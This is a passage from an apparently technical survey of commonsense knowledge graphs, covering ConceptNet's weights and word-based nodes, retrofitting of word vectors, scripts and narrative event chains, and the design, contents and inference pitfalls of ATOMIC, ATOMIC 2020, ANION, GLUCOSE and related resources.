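Each edge has a weight, which is the sum of the weights from every source that supports the statement, not a probability. The developers chose the value for each source ad hoc. Robyn Speer, ConceptNet's lead developer, explained this on the project's mailing list, in a thread Quan Liu started, *Can anyone tell me the meaning of the weight value in ConceptNet?* (2015). A volunteer's sentence usually adds 1. For example, (a fast car, CapableOf, pass a slow car) has a weight of 2.0 because two volunteers entered it, and (exercising, HasPrerequisite, motivation) has a weight of 1.0 because only one did.

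A high weight therefore mostly means that people thought of the same statement and phrased it similarly. *ConceptNet 3* reports that the top-scoring English statement in an earlier version was "Dogs are a kind of animal", which 101 people had entered independently. A high weight is useful evidence that a statement isn't nonsense, but it doesn't indicate how often the statement is true. An unusual but reliable fact may have a weight of 1.0 because only one person thought to enter it.

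ConceptNet's edge weights are hard to compare across sources. A user who read the code for version 5.6 found defaults of 0.25 or 1.0 for Wiktionary and 1.0 or 2.0 for WordNet, while edges from the game Verbosity ranged from 0.1 to more than 15. A low weight can still help identify a doubtful edge. For example, a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, has a Verbosity edge with a weight of 0.299 that lists "able" as the opposite of "cane", perhaps because a player was thinking of Cain and Abel.

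### Words as addresses

Every term in ConceptNet has an address made up of a language code and the term itself in lower case. The English term "United States" is /c/en/united_states. Relations have their own addresses, such as /r/UsedFor, which are the same for every language. A Portuguese sentence stating that food is for eating therefore uses the same relation as an English one.

Until version 5.4, the software also lemmatised English words, reducing them to a basic form. This put "drive" and "driving" in one node, but it also turned "United States" into "unite_state". ConceptNet 3 had used a cruder method, cutting off word endings and putting the remaining pieces in alphabetical order, so that "an endangered species of plant" became "endang plant speci". Havasi and colleagues knew that this would group some unrelated phrases, but considered the level of detail suitable for ambiguous text.

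Version 5.5 dropped lemmatisation. "Drive" and "driving" are now separate nodes, and a FormOf edge connects them. Speer and colleagues illustrate the change with a path of three edges:

```
(car, UsedFor, driving)
(driving, FormOf, drive)
(drive, HasPrerequisite, have license)
```

A program that follows these edges from "car" reaches "have license", which a driver needs. If the graph also contains (computer, HasA, drive), a program that starts from "computer" reaches the same "drive" node and continues to "have license", as if using a computer required a driving licence. Each edge is reasonable by itself, but the path is invalid because "drive" means a storage device in one edge and an activity in the next.

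ConceptNet's developers deliberately let one node stand for a word with several meanings. Speer and colleagues give the example of "lead", whose meanings include a metal and a dog's leash. A program can find the node for any word in a text without first working out which meaning the writer intended. Volunteers didn't have to choose a meaning either. In Cyc, by contrast, someone has to resolve every such ambiguity before entering a statement.

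ConceptNet's address format can distinguish some uses of a word. The address /c/en/lead/n covers only the noun, though the noun can still mean the metal or the leash. A search for plain "lead" also includes this address. Version 5.7 added finer addresses for sources that distinguish between meanings, as WordNet does. Speer had never seen a widely accepted list of word senses, so the project kept each source's own list, even though some of the senses overlap. Much of the data still consists of ambiguous words.

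Using words as nodes also creates the opposite problem, where one idea is split across several nodes. ConceptNet has separate edges for "a fast car" passing "a slow car" and for "fast cars" passing "slow cars", although the same two volunteers entered both. In the talk *ConceptNet in Context*, Speer (2020) gave the example of a program that searches for a link between "glass" and "recyclable materials" and finds nothing, because the graph has only (glass, ReceivesAction, recycled). Speer recommended approximate matching, possibly with word vectors.

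### How the graph adjusts word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. Programs calculate the lists from large amounts of text, so that words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. Retrofitting, which Faruqui and colleagues published in 2015, adjusts existing vectors so that words with a link between them in a knowledge graph move closer together. It looks for the new vectors that make the following total as small as possible:

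$$\Psi(Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \alpha_i \lVert q_i - \hat{q}_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{(i,j) \in E} \beta_{ij} \lVert q_i - q_j \rVert^2 \right]$$

Here $\hat{q}_i$ is the original vector of word i, learned from text, $q_i$ is its new vector, and Q stands for all the new vectors. The first term keeps each word close to its original position by penalising the squared distance it has moved, weighted by $\alpha_i$. The second term pulls neighbours in the graph together by penalising the squared distances between them. E is the set of edges, and $\beta_{ij}$ sets how heavily each edge counts, based on its weight in ConceptNet.

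Speer's talk illustrates the idea with "oak", "tree" and "furniture". Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but one number per word is enough to show the calculation. Suppose that the text places "tree" at 2, "oak" at 8 and "furniture" at 9, because people often write about oak furniture. (The numbers are invented.) The graph contains one edge, between "oak" and "tree". If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are all 1 and the edge counts once, the new positions x for "oak" and y for "tree" minimise

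$$(x-8)^2 + (y-2)^2 + (x-y)^2$$

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 2x − y = 8 and 2y − x = 2, so x = 6 and y = 4. The total falls from 36 to 12. "Furniture" has no edges, so it stays at 9. The distance from "oak" to "furniture" grows from 1 to 3, and the distance from "oak" to "tree" shrinks from 6 to 2.

Speer and Chin extended the method to words that have no original vector. For these words $\alpha_i$ is zero, so each moves to the weighted average of its neighbours. A Czech word can therefore get a useful vector from its English translations, even if the original vectors came only from English text.

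The formula uses the weights of the edges but not their relations. An Antonym edge between "hot" and "cold" would pull the two words together just as a Synonym edge would. The edge (dream, HasPrerequisite, sleep) would bring "dream" and "sleep" closer without recording which has to come first. Retrofitting can therefore improve a program's estimate of how closely two words are related, but it discards the information that makes event relations useful for reasoning.

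### Results in 2017

Speer and colleagues applied retrofitting to two widely used sets of vectors, word2vec and GloVe, and merged the results into a set they called ConceptNet Numberbatch. They first tested how closely its rankings of word pairs by relatedness matched human rankings. On all four English test sets, it did better than every other system they evaluated.

Another test used 374 analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each question gives a pair of words and asks which other pair has the same relationship. Numberbatch answered 56.1 percent correctly, compared with 48.6 percent for word2vec alone. This equalled the record set in 2006 by a system that spent nine days searching the web for answers. The average college applicant reportedly scored 57.0 percent. With so few questions, the margin of error was about five points either way, so the ranking of the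 top systems was uncertain.

The other test was the Story Cloze Test, in which a program reads a four-sentence story and chooses the sensible ending from two options. Guessing would score 50 percent, and people score close to 100. Speer and colleagues averaged the vectors of the words in the story and chose the ending with the closest average. Numberbatch scored 59.4 percent and LexVec, a set of vectors made without ConceptNet, scored 59.9, so the graph gave no visible advantage. But this method only measured whether an ending stayed on topic. It used none of ConceptNet's edges about causes or goals, so the result doesn't show whether those edges could help with stories. Speer and colleagues suggested treating 59 percent as a baseline that any useful representation of events should beat. Language models soon did much better, and in a 2020 talk Speer called the first GPT model's result on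 the test a breakthrough.

### Comparison with Cyc

ConceptNet's terms are words and phrases whose meaning depends on how people use them, whereas Cyc's terms are concepts that ontologists define through logical statements. Liu and Singh argue that this makes ConceptNet much easier to apply to ordinary text. A program that uses ConceptNet can look up the phrases in a sentence directly, but one that uses Cyc must first translate the sentence into CycL, Cyc's formal language, which requires resolving every ambiguity in it.

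ConceptNet also has no inference engine, meaning a program that derives new conclusions from stored statements by logical rules. The closest thing in the 2004 version was a search method called spreading activation, which starts at one node and passes a score along the edges to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on. A node scores higher if many strong paths lead to it. Users could limit the search to certain relations, such as those that lead forward in time, to get a list of events that might happen next. For the earlier scene in which a parent sees a daughter's first step, such a search might reach "smile", but it could not prove that the parent is the one smiling.

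A program cannot conclude anything from an edge that is missing from ConceptNet, whereas Cyc can treat its biological classification as complete. Speer warned users not to assume that ConceptNet is complete. It might contain only one statement about a topic, and that statement might be wrong.

### Is ConceptNet still maintained?

The latest release, version 5.8, came out on 20 May 2020. It updated the French and German Wiktionary data but not the English data, because the English Wiktionary had changed its formatting and the project's software could no longer read it. The newest edition of Numberbatch that the project has announced dates from August 2019.

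In April 2021, Speer left Luminoso, the text-analysis company where much of the later work on ConceptNet was done. In a last post on ConceptNet's blog, Speer wrote that "ConceptNet will continue" and directed readers to a new website. In August 2026, however, the blog still showed 5.8 as the newest version, and there had been no new release for more than six years. Havasi's page *ConceptNet* still lists Speer and three others as current collaborators, so the project hasn't formally closed, and the data remain free to use.

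## How does ATOMIC record what happens before and after an event?

ATOMIC's if-then entries are modeled directly on Event2Mind, a 2018 collection of people's motives and feelings. Both build on older work on sequences of events, especially scripts and narrative event chains.

### Scripts

Schank and Abelson introduced scripts in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) to represent what people know about everyday situations, and expanded the idea into a book in 1977. In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, also from 1975, Schank defined a script as a causal chain that describes the normal course of a familiar situation, in which each action creates the conditions for the next.

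The best-known example is a visit to a restaurant. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, print a version from the 1977 book, which in shortened form reads:

- Roles: customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner
- Props: tables, menu, food, bill, money, tip
- Entry conditions: the customer is hungry and has money
- Scenes: entering, ordering, eating, exiting
- Results: the customer has less money and is not hungry, and the owner has more money

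The roles and props are slots that a reader fills from the text. Suppose John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, pays and leaves. Eating isn't in the story, but a program that puts John in the customer slot and lasagna in the food slot can conclude that he ate lasagna. John remains the customer in every scene, so the program can also identify who paid.

Bower and colleagues tested whether people share such scripts by asking 33 Stanford students to list about 20 things that people do at a restaurant. The students mentioned 730 actions in total, and after the researchers merged synonyms, only four actions were listed by just one student. This suggests that the sequence is common knowledge, at least among people with similar backgrounds.

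However, someone had to write each script by hand, and each script covered only one situation. Schank gives the example of a man who wants to become chief supervisor at a plant and decides to get some arsenic. Readers understand the plan at once, although nobody has a script for it. Scripts also contained little about feelings. The restaurant script includes the customer's hunger, but not how the waiter feels about a missing tip.

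By 1980, Schank had doubts about how specific scripts should be. People in experiments by Bower and his co-authors had confused stories about visiting a dentist with stories about visiting a doctor. In *Language and Memory*, Schank (1980) concluded that people must store some of this knowledge more generally than in separate scripts for dentists and doctors.

### Narrative event chains

In 2008, Chambers and Jurafsky, in *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains*, had a program learn sequences of events from about a million news articles. The program follows one person, the protagonist, and records each verb together with the protagonist's grammatical role. It can learn, for example, that the object of "push" is often the subject of "fall", so the person who falls is the one whom somebody pushed. For two such events, a and b, it calculates a score called pointwise mutual information:

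$$\text{pmi}(a, b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

P(a, b) measures how often the two events share a participant, and P(a) and P(b) measure how common each event is. A score above zero means the events share a participant more often than expected by chance. To extend a chain, the program adds up each candidate event's scores with the events already in the chain. For a protagonist who pleads, admits something and is convicted, the program's top suggestion was that the protagonist is also sentenced. It also suggested an indictment, which comes before a conviction, so the events still had to be put in chronological order.

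A second program, trained on hand-labelled articles to judge whether one event happens before another, sorted the events. On 63 news stories, the combined system ranked the true order above a random one 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure rose to 89 percent for stories with at least ten ordered pairs of events.

The chains record much less than a script does. Each chain follows one participant, so a chain about a defendant leaves out the judge and the victim. The only relation between events is "before", which does not indicate whether one caused the other. Chambers and Jurafsky left preconditions and side effects for future work. The use of newspaper text also limited what the program could learn. Their two main examples of finished chains concern prosecutions and employment, which newspapers cover far more than making coffee.

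### Event2Mind

Rashkin, Sap and colleagues (2018) concentrated on motives and feelings in *Event2Mind*. They collected 24,716 event phrases and showed each to three crowd workers. The workers first decided whether PersonX causes the event willingly and, if so, wrote why. They then wrote how PersonX feels afterwards and, if the event affects anyone else, how those people feel. For "PersonX drinks a cup of coffee", the workers answered that PersonX wants to wake up and feels alert afterwards, and that nobody else is affected.

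Workers agreed only moderately on whether an event has a motive or affects others. Rashkin and colleagues considered this acceptable because such questions often have several right answers. After a test, for example, a person might feel relieved, stressed or both.

Event2Mind covers only people's states of mind before and after an event, so it can't record that someone has to make the coffee first, or that PersonX might go to work afterwards. It also describes each event separately. A script follows the same customer from the door to the cashier, but Event2Mind doesn't connect the PersonX of one phrase to the PersonX of another.

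### The nine relations

Sap and colleagues kept Event2Mind's three relations and added six. In the relations' names, "x" stands for PersonX and "o" for others, including people whom the phrase only implies, such as the dispatcher who answers when "PersonX calls the police".

The table below defines the relations and applies them to that event. Most of the answers come from ATOMIC, but the xReact answer comes from a similar event in Event2Mind, "PersonX reports to the police", and the oEffect answer is invented.

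| Relation | Question | Answer for "PersonX calls the police" |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why does PersonX cause the event? | to report a crime |
| xNeed | What does PersonX need to do before it? | to dial 911 |
| xAttr | How would someone describe PersonX? | lawful, responsible |
| xEffect | What happens to PersonX as a result? | starts to panic |
| xReact | How does PersonX feel afterwards? | anxious, worried, nervous |
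| xWant | What does PersonX want to do next? | to explain everything to the police |
| oEffect | What happens to others as a result? | receive a call |
| oReact | How do others feel afterwards? | worried |
| oWant | What do others want to do next? | to dispatch some officers |

Some of these relations are easy to confuse. An xIntent is the reason for the event, while an xWant is what PersonX would like to do afterward. An xEffect happens to PersonX without PersonX choosing it. For "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee", getting thanked is an xEffect, while adding cream and sugar is an xWant.

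Sap and colleagues group the relations in four ways:

| Relation | Content | Causal role | Whom it concerns | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Mental state | Cause | PersonX | Yes |
| xNeed | Event | Cause | PersonX | Yes |
| xAttr | Persona | Description | PersonX | No |
| xEffect | Event | Effect | PersonX | No |
| xReact | Mental state | Effect | PersonX | No |
| xWant | Event | Effect | PersonX | Yes |
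| oEffect | Event | Effect | Others | No |
| oReact | Mental state | Effect | Others | No |
| oWant | Event | Effect | Others | Yes |

Two of the classifications are slightly forced. An attribute such as "responsible" is neither voluntary nor involuntary, but it has to go in one of those two groups. A want is a state of mind, but ATOMIC treats it as a likely next event. The entry about the police means only that PersonX wants to explain everything, not that PersonX does so.

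Both causal relations, xIntent and xNeed, concern PersonX. Sap and colleagues left out the corresponding relations for other people because the person who acts is usually the one who causes the event. As a result, ATOMIC has no relation for a cause that is someone else's action. If PersonX calls the police because a burglar broke a window, the break-in can appear only indirectly, as part of PersonX's motive.

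The nine relations cover three of the six earlier questions about making PersonY's coffee. PersonX first has to put the coffee in the filter (xNeed), makes the coffee to be helpful (xIntent), and leaves PersonY grateful (oReact). This last answer is the one ConceptNet could not express clearly. ATOMIC's relations do not cover what coffee is, where to find it or what could prevent PersonX from making it, although a 2020 extension added relations for questions like these.

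### How the team built it

The first task was to make a list of base events, the short phrases about which workers would write inferences. It had four steps:

1. The team extracted common verb phrases from short stories, blogs, Google's counts of phrases in books, and the idioms in Wiktionary. A phrase had to occur at least 5 times in the stories or 100 times in the blogs. From the books, the team used only the 10,000 most common events.
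2. They replaced people with variables, as in "PersonX buys PersonY coffee".
3. They replaced details with a blank if the combination was too rare. "Drinks dark roast in the morning" could become "drinks ___ in the morning", for example.
4. For events with more than one mention of a person, three workers chose which mentions could refer to the same person. The team kept a version if at least two of them accepted it.

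The fourth step matters because "PersonX breaks PersonX's arm" describes an injury, while "PersonX breaks PersonY's arm" probably describes an assault. A similar check for Event2Mind removed 8,406 of 17,806 candidate events.

This left 24,313 base events, some of them violent. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for An Atlas of Machine Commonsense for If-Then Reasoning*, the team kept the violent ones on purpose because their consequences are also common sense.

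Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then wrote the inferences for more than $12 an hour. Four questionnaires covered intents and reactions, needs and wants, effects, and attributes. For each event and relation, up to three workers gave up to four answers each, so an event could receive at most 108 answers and received about 36 on average.

Some relations do not apply to every event, so workers first decided whether the question made sense. In the data, "none" means that a worker found nothing to write, and an empty list means that nobody worked on that relation. A "none" can be informative. In Hugging Face's copy of the 2020 extension, "PersonX accidentally spilled ___" has "none" three times under xIntent, which is correct because an accident is not intended.

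Sap and colleagues let workers write freely instead of choosing from fixed categories because learning a long list of categories would have slowed the workers down and left the team with fewer entries. The categories would also probably have been too narrow. For example, a list of possible reactions to a compliment might include "happy" but not "suspicious".

### What the collection contains

| Type of inference | Triples | Distinct nodes | Average words per node |
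|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 521,334 | 245,905 | 3.3 |
| Mental state | 212,598 | 51,928 | 2.1 |
| Persona | 143,176 | 11,495 | 1.0 |
| All | 877,108 | 309,515 | 2.7 |

(The three node counts add up to 187 fewer than the published total.)

Events account for about 59 percent of ATOMIC's triples, so mental states, the focus of Event2Mind, no longer make up the majority. Other workers judged a sample of the entries and accepted about 86 percent as valid.

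Because ATOMIC's nodes are free text, different wordings often split one idea across several nodes, as in ConceptNet. For one event about giving something up, Hugging Face's copy of the 2020 extension lists both "to find a new job" and "to search for a new job" as things PersonX might want. The splitting shows in the node counts, where only 47,356 nodes, or 15 percent, occur more than once. An event node appears in only about two triples on average, compared with about twelve for a persona node, which is usually a single adjective.

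As a result, most inferences in the graph have no links onward. A program can reach "to dial 911" from "PersonX calls the police", but it can go further only by matching that phrase to a base event with different wording, such as "PersonX dials 911".

### What an entry claims

An ATOMIC entry means roughly that the inference is likely if all you know is that the event happened. The entry has no probability attached, and the inference does not have to be true every time. Despite its name, xNeed does not record strict requirements. In an example from Sap and colleagues, a worker given "PersonX drinks coffee" could write that PersonX needed to brew coffee or needed to buy it. They wanted both answers because each fits a different situation. If the two were logical rules, they would imply that everyone who drinks coffee has both brewed it and bought it.

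Answers to the same question can conflict. *Dynamic Neuro-Symbolic Knowledge Graph Construction for Zero-shot Commonsense Question Answering* (2019) lists ATOMIC's inferences for an event in which PersonX trusts PersonY, including that PersonX feels "safe, not alone" and that PersonX "is betrayed". Both are reasonable guesses about what trust can lead to, but they probably apply to different situations.

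Blanks and ambiguous words make this problem worse, because each worker has to imagine what the phrase is about. For "PersonX abandons ___ altogether", the answers in Hugging Face's copy of the extension suggest that one worker imagined a farm and another a job. The xNeed answers include ploughing a field and handing in a resignation letter, while the xWant answers include selling the land and looking for a new job. A program that picks one answer from each list could easily pair the resignation letter with selling the land, though the two seem to come from different situations.

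### What happens when a program chains entries

Combining entries about different events is even riskier. In one of ATOMIC's examples, if PersonX pays PersonY a compliment, PersonY will want to compliment PersonX back. If Ann compliments Ben, this entry suggests that Ben will compliment Ann. A program can then apply the same entry to Ben's compliment and conclude that Ann will compliment Ben again, and so on without end.

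Probability theory explains what goes wrong. Let A be Ann's first compliment, B be Ben's reply, and C be Ann's second compliment. Then

$$P(C \mid A) = P(C \mid A, B)\,P(B \mid A) + P(C \mid A, \neg B)\,P(\neg B \mid A)$$

The entry describes what usually follows a compliment when nothing else is known, so it supports high values for P(B | A) and P(C | B). But the formula uses P(C | A, B), the chance that Ann compliments Ben again given that he was only returning her compliment. As a made-up example, suppose people return 70 percent of compliments but reply to only 5 percent of returned ones. A program that chains the entries would put the chance of both later compliments at 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, when the correct figure is 0.7 × 0.05, or 3.5 percent.

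A chain about the police shows how circumstances can disappear:

1. PersonX calls the police. According to ATOMIC, PersonX starts to panic.
2. Someone who panics may act strangely. (This link is not an ATOMIC entry, but it is plausible.)
3. PersonX acts strange. According to an entry in Hugging Face's copy of the 2020 extension, PersonX "is questioned by the police".

The chain seems to show that people who call the police come under suspicion for behaving oddly. Officers may well question the caller, but as a witness to the crime. The worker who wrote the last entry was probably imagining a suspicious stranger and could not have known that PersonX had called the police. By the third step, the program no longer has any information about the crime or the reason for PersonX's panic.

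The other participants are just as easy to mix up. ATOMIC records that when PersonX calls the police, others feel worried and others want to dispatch officers. The worried people are probably PersonX's family or neighbours, while those who want to dispatch officers work for the police. ATOMIC calls both groups "others", so a program could conclude that a worried neighbour wants to dispatch officers.

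Chaining ATOMIC's entries is not logically valid, and chaining can cause problems even for a relation where it is, such as "before." If running comes before falling, and falling before an injury, then running comes before the injury. Chambers and Jurafsky used this rule to expand their training data from 37,519 relations to 45,619, but their program then did slightly worse. They suspected that some of the original labels were inconsistent.

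### How a quantified rule differs

A logical rule can state the custom of returning compliments more carefully:

$$\begin{aligned}\forall x, y, e:\ & \text{Compliments}(e, x, y) \wedge \neg\exists d\ \text{Returns}(e, d) \\ & \Rightarrow \exists f\,[\text{Compliments}(f, y, x) \wedge \text{Returns}(f, e)]\end{aligned}$$

The formula means that if x compliments y in event e, and e does not itself return an earlier compliment, then there is another event, f, in which y returns the compliment. Because the quantifiers bind the variables, each letter stands for the same person or event throughout the rule. If x is Ann and y is Ben, the reply has to go from Ben to Ann.

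The condition about earlier compliments keeps the logical rule from producing the same endless exchange as the ATOMIC entry. Ben's compliment returns Ann's, so the rule does not apply to it, and a program cannot use the rule to predict another reply. Binding keeps track of who is who, but someone still has to write down the relevant circumstances.

Within a single entry, PersonX and PersonY each refer to the same person throughout, like bound variables. The labels can refer to different people across entries, because the person who acts is PersonX in every base event. If Ben receives a compliment and then gives one, he is PersonY in the first event and PersonX in the second, and the program has to work out the switch. A blank has no name, so an inference cannot refer back to it. If PersonX abandons "___", an entry cannot state that PersonX later misses that same thing.

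The logical rule is still too strong, since some people ignore compliments, so Cyc would treat it as a default. Writing such rules takes much more work than answering a questionnaire. At Cyc's estimate of 80 minutes per rule, writing 877,108 of them would take about 650 person-years. Cyc would need far fewer rules, but the figure shows why a team trying to cover 24,000 events would choose short answers in plain English.

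Sap and colleagues used these entries one step at a time, as examples from which language models could learn to write inferences about events outside the collection. They did not build a program to reason through long chains of entries.

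## How do later event resources handle obstacles, context and generalisation?

An ATOMIC entry links a short event phrase to a likely inference, but it doesn't record what could prevent the event or its outcome. ATOMIC 2020 added these obstacles. ATOMIC entries also don't describe the situation, so a program can't tell which effect goes with which motive. GLUCOSE added context by placing events in stories. Finally, ATOMIC entries don't show how far an inference generalises, such as whether what is true of drinking tea is also true of drinking cola. Abstract ATOMIC addressed this by replacing specific words with broader concepts.

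### Obstacles in ATOMIC 2020

*(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) combines ATOMIC with part of ConceptNet and new answers from crowd workers. It has 1.33 million triples and 23 relations in three groups.

| Group | Triples | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 923,657 | ATOMIC's original nine |
| Physical | 208,316 | ObjectUse (165,590), AtLocation (20,221), CapableOf (7,968), HasProperty (5,617), MadeUpOf (3,345), NotDesires (2,838), Desires (2,737) |
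| Event | 199,140 | HinderedBy (106,658), isFilledBy (33,266), isBefore (23,208), isAfter (22,453), HasSubEvent (12,845), Causes (376), xReason (334) |

About 69 percent of the triples are still social. The Causes relation, which is meant for effects outside human control, such as bad weather causing a power cut, has only 376 triples.

HinderedBy links an event to something that could stop it. To collect these triples, the team turned ATOMIC's base events into wishes, so that "X adopts a cat" became "X wants to adopt a cat", and asked workers for personal, situational and social reasons why X might not manage it. For example, X might be allergic to cats (personal), there might be no pet shops nearby (situational), or X's landlord might not allow pets (social).

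A HinderedBy triple can state what prevents an event, but not what prevents the event's usual effect. In the earlier example, the carpet keeps the dropped glass from breaking, but doesn't keep anyone from dropping it. HinderedBy can't express this because its head is an event, not the link between an event and its effect. A default rule in Cyc can have this kind of exception. Obstacles also have exceptions. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, being unable to read might stop X from writing stories, but this no longer seems likely if X has written stories before.

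ObjectUse records what people do with things. Workers named two to four common items needed for an event and what each was for. For "X eats popcorn", one item was a popcorn bucket, used to hold popcorn. In a second round, workers suggested unusual but feasible uses, such as wearing the bucket as a hat. Both kinds of use are labelled ObjectUse, so it is impossible to tell from the triple alone which is normal.

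Two other new relations, isBefore and isAfter, record the order of events. To collect them, workers wrote three-sentence stories around a base event. In one story, X wakes up 15 minutes late, is in a hurry to get to work, and then drives too fast. Another new relation, isFilledBy, lists things that could fill a blank in an event. For example, a cheater or a burglar could fill the blank in "X catches ___ in the act".

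Hwang and colleagues also took about 172,000 triples from ConceptNet, or roughly 5 percent of the 3.4 million English ones in version 5.7. They selected and checked them as follows:

1. They removed triples with a weight of 0.5 or less, which a pilot test had found unreliable.
2. They removed dictionary material, vague links such as RelatedTo, and taxonomic relations such as IsA, which they thought language models could easily supply.
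3. They removed geographic facts, such as that Shenzhen is in China.
4. They fitted the rest to ATOMIC's relations. HasPrerequisite became xNeed, for example, and MotivatedByGoal became either xIntent or xReason.
5. Workers judged a random 10 percent of each selected relation. They accepted at least 93 percent of the triples that went in without further editing.
6. For CapableOf, HasProperty and MotivatedByGoal, workers checked every triple, partly to remove prejudiced descriptions of people.

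ATOMIC 2020 adds relations for where to find coffee and what could prevent PersonX from making it. It can also record what coffee is made of and what it is like, but not what kind of thing it is, because it leaves out the IsA relation.

Later projects had language models write obstacles. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021) gave a model a list of examples, such as a peanut allergy that would stop Sydney from eating peanut butter, and had it complete the last one. *PlaSma* (2023) covered obstacles to whole plans, such as a cracked phone screen that could disrupt a seven-step plan for using social media.

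### When an event does not happen

If an allergy stops X from adopting a cat, a program also needs to know what follows from not adopting one. ATOMIC has little to offer here, since only 2.1 percent of its events are negative. Jiang, Bosselut and colleagues (2021), in *I'm Not Mad*, addressed this with ANION, a collection of 627,042 inferences about 22,483 events that negate or contradict events in ATOMIC. It uses ATOMIC's nine relations and has three kinds of event:

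- Logical negations (8,285 events) add "not", as in "X does not play the piano".
- Semi-logical negations (5,019) use other negative words or word parts, such as "never", "refuses" or "un-".
- Commonsense contradictions (9,179) have no negative word but are at odds with the original event. "X eats a salad" contradicts "X eats a hamburger", for example.

Software produced the first two kinds from ATOMIC's events, and the team removed awkward results. Crowd workers wrote the contradictions and the inferences for all three kinds.

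A program cannot work out what follows from a negated event by negating the inferences for the original event. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, if X puts a potato in the oven, X probably wants to make dinner. If X does not put it in the oven, X may still want to make dinner, because people would hardly mention the oven unless X was doing something else with the potato, such as microwaving it. But ignoring the negation can be just as misleading. Given "X opposes racism", a language model trained on ATOMIC output that X intends to be a racist.

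A negated event still lacks context. Someone who doesn't adopt a cat may be disappointed if an allergy prevented it, but won't be if they never wanted a cat. HinderedBy can supply the allergy as the obstacle, and ANION can supply the reaction, but nothing connects the two.

### Stories as context

*GLUCOSE* (Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues, 2020) criticises ATOMIC for mixing answers that belong to different situations, as in the earlier example of the farm and the job.

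GLUCOSE avoids this by basing its questions on sentences in short stories. In one story, Gage is riding his bike when a car turns in front of him. He turns sharply, falls off and skins his knee. Workers answered ten questions, called dimensions, about the sentence in which Gage turns his bike. The answers below are from GLUCOSE, except for number 6, which repeats what happens next in the story.

| Dimension | Answer for "Gage turned his bike sharply" |
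|---|---|
| 1. Event that causes or enables it | A car turned in front of him |
| 2. Emotion or drive that motivates it | Gage wants safety |
| 3. Location that enables it | Gage was close to a car |
| 4. Possession that enables it | Gage possesses a bike |
| 5. Other attribute that enables it | None |
| 6. Event that it causes or enables | Gage fell off his bike |
| 7. Emotion that it causes | None |
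| 8. Change of location | Gage was further from the car |
| 9. Change of possession | None |
| 10. Other change | None |

ATOMIC has no separate relations for location or possession. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) used pattern matching to sort the changes that ATOMIC records for a sample of 2,000 events. Only 0.8 percent were changes of location and 8.5 percent were changes of possession. This crude method left 77 percent of the changes in a generic category, so the true shares could be higher.

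Workers wrote each GLUCOSE answer twice, once as a specific statement about the story and once as a general rule. The specific statement for the first dimension is that a car turned in front of Gage, which caused or enabled him to turn his bike. The general rule replaces the car with "Something A", the bike with "Something B" and Gage with "Someone A", and adds that Something B is Someone A's vehicle. GLUCOSE writes its rules in simple English, but this one is easy to put into logical notation, with a for the first thing, b for the vehicle and p for the person:

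$$\text{TurnsInFrontOf}(a, b) \wedge \text{VehicleOf}(b, p) \Rightarrow \text{TurnsAwayFrom}(p, b, a)$$

If a bus turns in front of Ann's van, a is the bus, b is the van and p is Ann, so the rule predicts that Ann will steer the van away from the bus. As in the earlier rule about compliments, each letter refers to the same thing throughout, and several people can have separate labels instead of all being "others".

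Generalising often takes more than replacing names. For the second dimension, a worker rewrote "Gage turned his bike" as a statement that someone moves away from something dangerous. Wanting to be safe explains the turn only because the car was a danger, so the worker had to include the danger in the general statement.

A general rule can still contain details that belong only to its story. In one GLUCOSE story, Karen makes a pan of lasagna and takes it to a party. One worker generalised this to the rule that preparing a dish causes or enables someone to take it to an event. Preparing a dish does make this possible, but people eat most home-cooked dinners at home. GLUCOSE doesn't record whether the worker meant "causes" or "enables", because the team merged the two after workers often disagreed about the difference.

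GLUCOSE contains about 670,000 annotations, or 335,000 pairs of specific statements and general rules, from 4,881 stories written in language simple enough for children aged five to eight. Three workers annotated each selected sentence. Each worked through all ten dimensions, which kept that worker's motives and effects consistent. On average, a worker spent just under nine minutes on a sentence and filled in 4.5 dimensions, so each pair took about two minutes.

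Not every annotation added new knowledge. Mostafazadeh and colleagues checked 100 samples for each of the first and sixth dimensions. At least one worker had mentioned something outside the story in 66 samples for the first dimension and 63 for the sixth. In the remaining samples, workers only made explicit a causal link between things already in the story, which can still be useful.

Personality can also serve as context. *PCoKG* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2026) adds one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types to each inference. A language model role-playing each type wrote all 521,316 entries, which cover some 15,000 ATOMIC events. To improve the answers, one model argued that an answer suited the type, another argued that it did not, and a third decided. When X locks Y's keys in Y's car, the motive given is "just for fun" if X is the outgoing ENFP type, and to test how quickly Y responds if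 X is the analytical INTJ type.

Three psychology students rated a sample of 1,440 entries for how well they matched the personality type, and the average rating was 1.63 out of 2. This shows that the model followed common descriptions of the types, but it doesn't show that people of those types behave this way. Psychologists have also criticised the Myers-Briggs system. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) uses culture rather than personality as the context, and links actions into if-then chains.

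### Which inferences survive generalisation?

ATOMIC 2020 records that someone with the flu may want to get hydrated, but has no such entry for someone with a cold. *Acquiring and Modeling Abstract Commonsense Knowledge via Conceptualization* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2022) argues that collecting more events will never close such gaps. It reports that ATOMIC's events mention only 0.34 percent of the reasonably common concepts in Probase, a taxonomy of 2.7 million concepts compiled from web pages.

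They used this taxonomy to build Abstract ATOMIC, in which an event can contain a general concept in square brackets. The process has four steps:

1. Pick out part of an event, such as "coca cola" in "PersonX drinks coca cola".
2. Replace it with a broader concept that fits. Coca-Cola is both a beverage and a company, but "PersonX drinks [company]" makes no sense.
3. Collect the inferences for all ATOMIC events that belong under the new phrase, and keep those that are typical of the whole class. Having to buy the drink is typical of beverages in general, but having to boil water is not, although it is typical of tea.
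4. Apply the surviving inferences to new events.

Root beer shows how the last step works:

```
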